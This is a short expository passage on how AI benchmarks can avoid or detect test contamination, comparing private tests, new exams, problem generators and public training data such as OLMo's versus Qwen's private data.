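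A private test avoids contamination, but outsiders can't inspect it. They can find questionable labels in PRMBench, for example, only because its items are public. New exams are public and clean at first, but they are small and don't stay clean for long. A program that generates problems can produce a clean test at any time, and its code can be public, but so far this works best for narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

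Publishing the training data would also help people check for contamination. Qwen's training data is private, so Wu and colleagues had to infer contamination from the test problems the model could complete. Anyone can search OLMo's public training data for a test problem before relying on OLMo's score.
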